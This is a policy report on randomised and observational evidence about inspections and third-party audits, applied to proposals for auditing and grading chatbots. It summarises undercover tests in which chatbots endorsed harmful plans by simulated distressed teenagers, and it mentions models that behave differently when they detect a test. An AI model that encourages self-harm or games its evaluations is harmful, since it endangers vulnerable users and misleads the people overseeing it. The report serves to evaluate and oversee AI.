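Laws such as California's rest on the idea that companies behave better when outsiders check them. Ordinary inspection records are weak evidence for this, because authorities tend to visit companies they already suspect. A factory that inspectors visit often may have more accidents than one they never visit, even if each visit prevents some. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a lottery decides which factories inspectors visit, the visited and unvisited factories should be alike in other respects, and any later difference in accidents is due to the visits or to chance. Such experiments are rare, and the main ones cover workplace injuries, factory pollution, hospital standards and restaurant hygiene.

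### Inspections and workplace injuries

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) reported to Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. A comparison of 818 workplaces could miss a small effect on jobs, though probably not a large one.

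The same three researchers then studied a much larger federal programme. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect among those with two to four times the average injury rate. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counted over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The foundation therefore calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

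*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger effect from the same programme. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Part of the gap probably comes from how the lottery worked in practice. About a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected, and about a quarter of the others were inspected anyway within three years. This shrinks the measured difference between the groups, and the researchers have produced estimates that try to correct for it. The 3% figure has the advantage that the researchers committed to its method in advance. Inspecting a dangerous workplace probably prevents injuries, but the effect may be smaller than the Californian study suggested.

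In both studies, workplaces that were not visited could still expect an inspection one day. The comparisons therefore measure what a visit adds, but not how the general threat of inspection affects all employers. That threat could matter more or less than the visits.

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so it matters which ones they choose. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by inspecting workplaces where a statistical model predicted that inspections would reduce injuries most, instead of those with the highest past injury rates. They calculated this from the lottery data and did not test the new targeting in a trial. The method also depends on injury figures for each workplace, and neither California nor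 New York collects comparable figures for chatbots.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on private auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A court scheme dating from 1996 requires plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and files a report with the state's Pollution Control Board. The plant picks the auditor and pays the fee. Plants under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. With fees that low, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

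Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the old rules and changed the rules for the other 233 during the audit years 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
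- They paid the auditor from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the engineers' reading for each pollutant from the auditor's. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, a measure of spread, to put pollutants with different units on one scale. They then averaged the water scores and the air scores separately and took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that auditor and engineers agreed. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

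Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not know that this might happen. They had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and 73% as between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the engineers' measurements. Under the new rules, this gap shrank by 23 points, to about 5. The standard error was about 4 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

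Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore cannot be due entirely to better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants also became cleaner, although this evidence is weaker. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with a standard error of 0.10. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to how the Board enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded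 a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The Gujarat experiment introduced its changes as a package, so the researchers cannot say how much each contributed. People often cite it as proof that companies should not pay their own auditors, but it tested that change only in combination with the others. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones even if a common pool paid the fees. Auditors who hoped to be rehired would have reason to stay lenient despite occasional re-checks, and auditors who earned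 more but faced no re-checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. Two years may also be too short to see whether auditors and re-checkers would start to collude.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Hospital accreditation bodies usually fix the date of a visit 6 to 12 months ahead. Critics say this encourages hospitals to make themselves look better than usual for the visit. Denmark's accreditation institute considered ending advance notice and paid for a trial. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues ran it at 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals and reported it in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017).

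A trial by Ehlers and colleagues compared announced and unannounced inspections at 23 hospitals. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the surveyors and assumed that two days of checks would come just before it. The checks took place then at 11 hospitals and about three months earlier at the other 12. Teams drawn at random from the same nine surveyors checked 113 indicators, on matters such as patient identification and safe surgery, and made 16,202 usable measurements. Hospitals consistently met the standard in 96.0% of measurements on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones. After adjustment, the unannounced figure was 0.6 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of five points, which the interval rules out.

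This is good evidence that surprise revealed little in these hospitals at that time, but poor evidence about surprise in general, because the hospitals had almost no reason to prepare. Their results were not made public and did not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date may not have prepared. Danish hospitals were also already performing well, so they had little to hide. The trial measured only what surveyors found on a single visit. Supporters of unannounced visits also expect hospitals to keep up their standards all year if inspectors might arrive on any day, and testing that would take several years of inspections with real consequences.

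Advance notice would probably matter more for a chatbot than for a hospital. A hospital cannot retrain its nurses in an afternoon, but an operator that learns of a test can tighten the chatbot's instructions within minutes and loosen them again when the test ends. In Gujarat, plants knew the audit dates under both sets of rules, and only the re-checks were unannounced, so that experiment does not isolate the effect of surprise any better than the Danish one.

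### How much inspectors disagree

An inspection can also fail because the result depends on who carries it out. In 2014 the health department of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, began a trial with Stanford researchers to find out how much its restaurant inspectors differed. Ho (2017) describes the design in *Does Peer Review Work?* Half of the inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting restaurants with a colleague. The two scored violations separately and then compared results. These inspectors also met weekly to discuss the most confusing rules. The other half worked as before.

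The paired inspectors disagreed in 60% of inspections, although they saw the same kitchen at the same time. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, add that they disagreed on major health code items, and often cited these differently even when they agreed on the risk. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched a cook make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and could not agree whether it was a violation. Ho notes that the federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages and that inspections are also inconsistent in other fields. In nuclear safety, the share of violations detected ranges from under 10% to over 60%, depending on the inspector.

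Ho measured the programme's effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that members of both groups had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations they recorded by 17% to 19%. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously recorded very few, so the results also became more consistent. The county has since made peer review permanent. In 2005 the department had introduced a simpler remedy, a checklist for about half of the violations in its code, but *Do Checklists Make a Difference?* found no detectable effect on what inspectors recorded.

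More recorded violations do not necessarily mean safer food, and the peer review trial did not measure illness, but a second King County trial did. The department phased in restaurant grades, which each restaurant had to display, in random order. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) presents this design as a practical way to test a policy that officials intend to adopt everywhere. Separately trained observers also visited restaurants and recorded risky practices without telling the owners what they found. After 18 months, according to Ho and Elias, the grades had made no appreciable difference to illness, hospital stays or risky practices. But the county's own inspectors had begun to cite fewer critical violations, apparently because they were reluctant to give a restaurant a bad public grade.

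New York's law requires someone to decide whether a chatbot's reply flatters a child, which is less clear than whether a dressing contains raw egg, so two officials could easily disagree. Such disagreement is easier to check for chatbots than for restaurants, since any number of people can score the same transcript without a site visit. The grading trial bears on California's requirement that operators publish a summary of each audit. If inspectors with secure government jobs became more lenient when their findings were displayed, auditors paid by the companies they audit may do so too.

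### California's audit rules and the Gujarat design

By leaving operators to choose and pay their own auditors, California has adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The operator |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | The operator |
| Fee | Negotiated | Fixed, enough to cover the work | Negotiated |
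| Second team repeats some tests | Not routinely | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required |
| Pay depends on accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year | No |
| Regulator receives the full report | Yes | Yes | Only "for cause" |

Gujarat also had safeguards, some of them stricter than the registration and independence rules in California's AB 1405. Its regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each to 15 plants a year, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off auditors who filed false reports, but it had no routine way of finding out which reports were false.

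Much will depend on whether California uses its register of auditors to examine their past work or only to list their names.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several of the missing parts. They focus mainly on the most capable AI models, but also want auditors to cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. They recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. They are more tentative about payment, and say that alternatives to payment by the audited company need urgent exploration.

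Auditors of chatbots might be more honest than those in Gujarat. The companies are richer, so they are less likely to pay less than a real audit costs, and a few large audit firms would have reputations to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a concentrated market, but they say recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight. Their list of troubled markets includes credit rating, where a few large agencies dominate. Concentration would also make each client more valuable, because an auditor who lost OpenAI or Google might not find another client of that size, whereas one who lost one of 15 textile plants could replace it.

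Random assignment would need some adjustment. Auditors need time to learn how a large AI company tests its systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor assigned to complex audits might stay for more than a year. In Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the common pool, but a permanent scheme would probably need a levy on operators.

Re-checks are the hardest part to copy faithfully. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days after the auditor, and compared it with a numerical limit. A chatbot may be running on a different model ten days after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, yet California's audits will normally be two years apart. A re-check would be fair to the auditor only if the operator had kept the version that the auditor tested, with its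 settings. The re-check would then cost less than in Gujarat, because the second team could rerun the same conversations remotely. A chatbot's answers vary between runs, so both teams would need to repeat each conversation many times and compare rates of bad replies.

### Running such a trial on chatbots

None of these experiments concerned software, and all of them measured outcomes that are easier to record than psychological harm. OSHA's researchers could count days away from work, and the engineers in Gujarat could weigh particles in smoke. Companies do not already have to report any comparable measure of loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. A trial could instead count dangerous replies in test conversations, but that would be closer to counting violations in a kitchen than to counting people who fell ill. In King County, recorded violations changed without any visible change in health.

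Chatbot trials would also have few companies to randomise. OSHA's lottery covered more than 13,000 workplaces and still left the main result uncertain, while a handful of operators run the most popular chatbots. A regulator would learn little by splitting those operators into two groups. It might randomise among the many small companion apps, or bring operators under a new rule in random order, as King County did with restaurants. It could also draw lots to decide which updates to a large chatbot receive an outside check before release. That would yield many more comparisons and could show whether checks reduce dangerous replies about suicide. It would be less useful for studying harms that build up over a year, because by then the same users would have talked to both checked and unchecked versions.

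## What food inspection records show

Trials like those in Gujarat and King County are rare, so most of what people know about inspection comes from ordinary records such as health department scores, hospital patient counts and outbreak reports. These records are plentiful but hard to interpret. A violation is recorded only if the inspector notices it and writes it down, so a falling count can mean cleaner kitchens or less careful inspectors. Illness figures miss most cases. In Los Angeles County in the late 1990s, laboratories confirmed about 1,700 salmonella infections a year, while hospitals recorded about 213 admissions, few enough for one outbreak to distort the trend. Outbreak investigations explain in detail how one plant failed, but they don't cover plants with equally bad records whose customers stayed well.

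### Did restaurant grades reduce illness?

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades to display to customers. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness then fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. They also found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted grades since, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

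Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome of the King County grading trial. They calculated that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect with so few admissions, and then investigated why a fall had looked so clear in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state from 1995 to 1999. This comparison works only if illness in both places would have followed the same trend without restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses from 1990 to 2015. The longer series shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which peaked in the south of the state around 1994. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region as egg producers began testing and vaccinating their flocks. Northern California was a poor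 comparison because it had no such outbreak. Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

The researchers then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998, although no county there had changed its policy. The model produced an "effect" of 24% to 27%, the same as for Los Angeles in their data.

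There was also a problem in the equation. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. The calculation should be:

effect of grades = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

The following are the changes in log admissions after grading began, with the rest of Southern California as "elsewhere". A change of −0.19 means that admissions fell by about 17%.

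| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The effect is therefore close to zero. But the original equation used a single trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles. Here that trend is about −0.05, the average of a fall and a rise, and it matches neither. Compared with this trend, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen more than expected and other admissions to have risen more than expected, so the equation gives an effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%. The error matters less when the whole state is the comparison, where correcting it shrinks the estimates by a third or more but does not reduce them to zero. They become statistically indistinguishable from zero once the researchers also count campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that the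 2003 study left out.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to central and northern California, but accepted that it was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the full benefit would have had to reach ten counties within three months, before inspectors could have visited most of the 20,000 or more restaurants in Los Angeles. Spillovers on that scale would also undermine the design of the 2003 study, which relied on comparisons between neighbouring areas.

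The re-analysis convincingly shows that the fall in admissions is not good evidence that grades work, but it doesn't show that grades are useless. The corrected estimate for mandatory grades is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged in an earlier abstract that the better designs cannot reliably detect even substantial effects. The randomised King County trial found no appreciable effect on illness either.

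### Businesses that can see the inspector coming

Evidence from food businesses, which can lose customers or their permits after a bad inspection, suggests that surprise inspections make a difference. They made none in the Danish hospital trial, where a bad result had no consequences for the hospital.

In Las Vegas, one inspector often visits several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall. The first visit is a surprise, but news of it can reach the other restaurants before the inspector does. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was visited first with its results when it was visited later. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21% more penalty points and recorded 31% more critical violations, the kind most directly tied to illness. The difference was concentrated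 in problems that staff can fix quickly. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) found a smaller gap in Los Angeles County, about 8% for all violations and 16% for the most serious ones. The county's data did not record the order of visits within a day, so the comparison group included some surprise inspections, which probably shrank the gap.

The pandemic allowed a sharper test of advance notice in Maricopa County, Arizona. From May 2020, the county inspected kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at an agreed time, while inspectors kept arriving unannounced at most other food businesses. Dirt is harder to see on video, so a drop in recorded violations would not by itself show that advance notice mattered. Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, therefore looked at five rules that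 inspectors check the same way in both formats, for example by having staff hold a thermometer in the food or dip a test strip in the cleaning solution. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and the drop disappeared when unannounced visits resumed.

Violations of all kinds were then 28% more common than before the pandemic. Makofske attributes the increase to kitchens relaxing between inspections because they knew when they would be checked. Hospitals and nursing homes had other problems in those years, and comparing them with ordinary restaurants may not fully account for those problems. But the five-rule result is hard to explain except by preparation for inspections. The increase was particularly large among higher-risk businesses that had done badly in 2018, and negligible among lower-risk ones with perfect records. Makofske concludes that the county could improve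 compliance at no extra cost by moving some inspections from the second group to the first.

### The inspector's working day

The number of violations recorded also varies with the inspector and the inspector's schedule. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) found that inspectors cite about 3% fewer violations at each successive visit of the day, and 5% fewer when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. They also carry over impressions from one business to the next, so each extra violation at one raises the count at the following one by 1.5%. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that Florida inspectors new to a restaurant tended to report 27% more violations, although that figure comes from raw data and may partly reflect which restaurants get a new inspector.

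These effects are modest compared with the disagreements between inspectors in King County. The published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) estimates that inspectors would find 11% more violations if tiredness had no effect and the carry-over from bad kitchens doubled. This estimate counts the carry-over as useful vigilance, though some of it could be unfair to the next restaurant.

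Ibanez and Toffel's estimates of the resulting health benefits are much less certain. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported an estimate of 19 million fewer illnesses a year. The final *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* gives 21 million and shows how such estimates are calculated. Ibanez and Toffel divided the 20% fall in hospital admissions from the 2003 Los Angeles study by the 5% rise in inspection scores. They therefore assumed that each 1% increase in violations found prevents 4% of admissions, so finding 11% more violations would prevent 44%. This calculation has no basis if grades did not cause the fall in admissions in Los Angeles.

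### A 96% score at Jensen Farms

On 25 July 2011 a private auditor visited the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, and gave it a score of 96% and a rating of "superior". The farm paid for the audit, which its buyers expected. Six days later the first victim of a *Listeria* outbreak fell ill. Investigators counted 147 people who fell ill in 28 states, 33 of whom died.

FDA inspectors arrived in September and found *Listeria* on the equipment and on melons in cold storage. Water pooled on the floor, and the farm was washing its melons on second-hand potato machinery that was hard to clean. It had also replaced a chlorinated-water system with one that used no disinfectant. The auditor had noted the lack of disinfectant at the start of the audit report, but the score added up many separate items, and the farm still received 96%.

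The Jensen Farms auditor recorded the most serious hazard in the building, but the scoring system gave it almost no weight, so the failure can't simply be blamed on a corrupt auditor, as it could in Gujarat. Mökander (2023) warns in *Auditing of AI*, a review of auditing and its lessons for AI, that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security and so increases the danger. Buyers who relied on the Jensen Farms score were arguably worse off than buyers with no score at all, because the score gave them a reason not to ask further questions.

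### Sixty-nine violations at Boar's Head

State employees inspected the Boar's Head plant in Virginia on behalf of FSIS. A federal assessment in 2022 described major deficiencies there, including rust, mould and holes in the walls. In the year to early August 2024, inspectors filed 69 reports of violations, including insects, puddles of blood on a floor and a rancid smell in a cooler.

People began falling ill in late May 2024. In July, Maryland officials found *Listeria* in an unopened package of Boar's Head liverwurst, and tests matched it to the outbreak strain. Boar's Head recalled its liverwurst and some other meats on 26 July, then widened the recall to more than 7 million pounds of products four days later. FSIS stopped production only after the wider recall. The company traced the contamination to a process it used only for liverwurst, and closed the plant in September.

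Boar's Head corrected each violation, but inspectors had no rule for when repeated violations should halt production. Since January 2025, FSIS has required inspectors at plants that make ready-to-eat food to check specific *Listeria* risk factors every week, so that supervisors can identify problem plants sooner.

Whether the 69 reports were a usable warning, or only look damning in hindsight, depends on how many other plants had as many and caused no outbreak. If the number of reports needed to stop production were set too low, the stoppages would be expensive, and managers would press inspectors to write less down.

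### Inspections that never took place

Unlike FSIS, FDA often fails to send inspectors at all. In January 2025 GAO reported that the agency had missed its food inspection targets since fiscal year 2018. The shortfall was greatest abroad. The 2011 food safety act implied 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but FDA averaged about 917, or 5% of that number, between 2018 and 2023. The pandemic and a shortage of staff each explain some of the shortfall. In July 2024 the agency had 432 investigators to inspect food facilities in the US and abroad.

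Foreign plants have also usually known when to expect inspectors. In May 2025 FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories that supply American food and medicines, building on pilots in India and China. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had advance warning. FDA does not choose plants at random, so the difference may reflect which ones it visits. Makofske's results suggest that inspectors would have found still more deficiencies without the warning. Surprise visits abroad help only at the plants that receive them, and at 917 visits a year most plants will not.

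### A public safety grade for chatbots

A regulator could give each chatbot a letter grade and require operators to show it in app stores and on the sign-up page. People respond to such labels. When the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9% and made the restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. Grades may influence chatbot users less, since someone attached to a companion can't find the same one elsewhere. Parents choosing an app for a child are more likely to use the grades.

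What the grade measures matters more than how it looks. Documents are the easiest thing to score, because an inspector only has to check whether the operator has a crisis protocol, a child safety policy and a recent audit. An operator could have all three and its chatbot could still discuss methods of suicide with a 14-year-old late in a long conversation, much as Jensen Farms could reach 96% without disinfectant. A better grade would be based on how often the chatbot gives dangerous replies in realistic conversations, including long ones. Some failures should also cap the grade, however well the chatbot does elsewhere. Even then, someone would have to show that chatbots with better grades do less harm, since nobody has clearly shown that restaurants with better grades do.

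An announced test would be almost useless, since an operator can prepare for it within minutes. Testers would need to use ordinary-looking accounts, vary their conversations and return at unpredictable times, though some models behave differently when they detect a test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list unannounced and continuous assessments among the options for checking AI companies from within, and prefer continuous ones because the systems change so quickly. A grade should also lapse when the chatbot changes materially. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

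The people who score the transcripts need some protection from the biases that affect food inspectors. A regulator can hide the operator's name and shuffle the transcripts so that no company's transcripts are always scored at the end of a shift. Stopping grades from drifting upwards is harder. Transparency Policy, a research project on public disclosure, cites work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego, and King County's inspectors cited fewer critical violations once their findings became public. If a second team rescored a random sample, the regulator could at least see the drift.

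A low grade must also have consequences that do not depend on users noticing it. The regulator could decide in advance that a certain rate of dangerous replies triggers a retest within days, that a second failure closes the chatbot to minors, and that repeated failures of the same kind count together even if the operator fixes each one, as Boar's Head did with its problems. New York's courts can already shut a chatbot down, but no American law ties that step to a test result.

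Judging whether such a grade worked would require figures on harm from several years before it began, and from comparable chatbots without a grade. Governments tend to act after a scandal, when harm may be near its peak and companies are already changing their products. If reports of chatbot-related self-harm fell in the year after grades appeared, the cause might be a safer model that every operator had adopted in the meantime, rather than the grades.

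## Testing chatbots by posing as users

The closest equivalent to an unannounced inspection of a chatbot is a test in which someone opens an account, poses as an ordinary user and records the replies. EU officials can legally do this under a cover identity, but charities, academics and journalists have run most of the published tests. Chatbot companies reportedly test each other this way too. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors for Meta used fake teenage accounts to send high-risk prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

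### A teenager's account on ChatGPT

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of filters, settings and interface features for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. A laboratory run by the charity Common Sense Media had already spent weeks sending prompts to ChatGPT from accounts registered to teenagers. After the launch, it repeated many of them on the same kinds of accounts, which allowed a comparison of responses before and after the change. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts from the two rounds and rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

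After the launch, ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay and more often advised teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, but other results got worse. Clinical reviewers had marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of marked prompts. A test with about 300 in each round would usually detect a ten-point drop, but a test with 50 usually would not.

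The testers also checked whether ChatGPT warned parents. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for an hour, and no alert arrived. They received four alerts in all, each on an account with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. OpenAI later said its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That could explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler says the testers saw failures well after those first hours. Someone who had tested only new accounts might have concluded that the alerts never worked.

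The Institute takes money from industry, including the makers of some of the products it tests, though it says it controls its own findings. Fowler writes on its behalf, so the two accounts come from one source.

### Replika, Character.AI and talking toys

Companion apps are harder to test in bulk because most have no interface for outside software. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a program operate a web browser instead. They created nine personas: a man and a woman for each of four conditions (depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder), and one man from the incel community, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the personas' messages, and a second program returned any that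 were out of character for rewriting.

Each persona had a paid Replika account, with the chatbot set up as a romantic partner. New accounts often behave differently from established ones, so the persona first chatted about childhood, work and hobbies for about 40 exchanges. It then went through nine scenarios, four of them specific to its condition, each lasting up to 15 turns. GPT-5 labelled each reply as harmful or harmless. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were labelled harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies in the same scenarios.

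Replika was seldom hostile. About 91% of its replies supported or mirrored what the persona had just said, and the harmful replies came when the persona had said something dangerous. When a persona with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika promised to support the plan "no matter what". None of its replies to open talk of suicide were harmful, but 62.5% of its replies were harmful in a scenario about making up for food already eaten. The 62.5% figure seems to come from only two conversations, one with each of the eating-disorder personas.

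The scoring adds more uncertainty. In a sample of 250 exchanges, GPT-5's safety labels agreed with a human's 86.8% of the time. With an error rate of 13%, GPT-5 cannot measure a harm rate of 15% very precisely, although the gap between the two apps is probably too wide to come from scoring errors alone. The results also describe the apps at one moment, and Juneja and Lomidze warn that later updates may change them.

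An earlier and smaller simulation found a similar weakness. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as troubled teenagers and put six bad ideas to each of ten bots. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, including 7 of the 12 put to the two companion bots. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity".

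Testers can examine chatbot toys in the same way, by buying them and talking to them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of four such toys. One discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not raised. Some told the testers where a child could find matches or knives, and two discouraged them from leaving. In a toy for small children, one such conversation is alarming, however rarely it happens. FoloToy took its Kumma bear, one of the four toys, off sale after the report.

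### Teenagers who push back

The largest recent study, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested models rather than apps. It collected 32,555 conversations with 18 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, through the interfaces that software developers use. The tests therefore left out the age settings, parental alerts and extra filters of the public products.

Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which began with 106 scenarios about a teenager aged 13 to 17. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the researchers copied the conversation and continued it twice, once with the teenager agreeing and once declining. Any later difference in the replies came from the teenager's answer or from ordinary variation in the chatbot's output. These branches produced 983 versions of the scenarios.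 Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the conversations against 22 safety criteria.

The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time without special instructions. When the researchers told them that the user was a teenager and that safety came first, the rate fell to 24.9%. Both figures count a criterion as failed in a scenario if the chatbot failed it in any branch, so they overstate the chance that a single conversation goes wrong. Without the instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, at 14.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.4%.

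The instructions mainly changed behaviour that they explicitly mentioned. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, though most of the later replies met the standard only in part. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, similarly found that newer chatbots respond better to explicit statements about suicide but still have trouble detecting risk when a young person is less direct.

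For chatbots with no special instructions, failure rates on diagnosing mental illness and on helping with substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager objected to a refusal. The researchers examined the reasoning text that nine of the models produced before replying. When this text mentioned a risk but did not include a plan for every step the criteria required, 58% of replies failed, almost as many as when it did not mention the risk (66%). When it included a plan for every step, 14% failed. A tester with an ordinary account could have seen the bad replies, but probably not that the reasoning text had mentioned the risk.

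### How many conversations are enough

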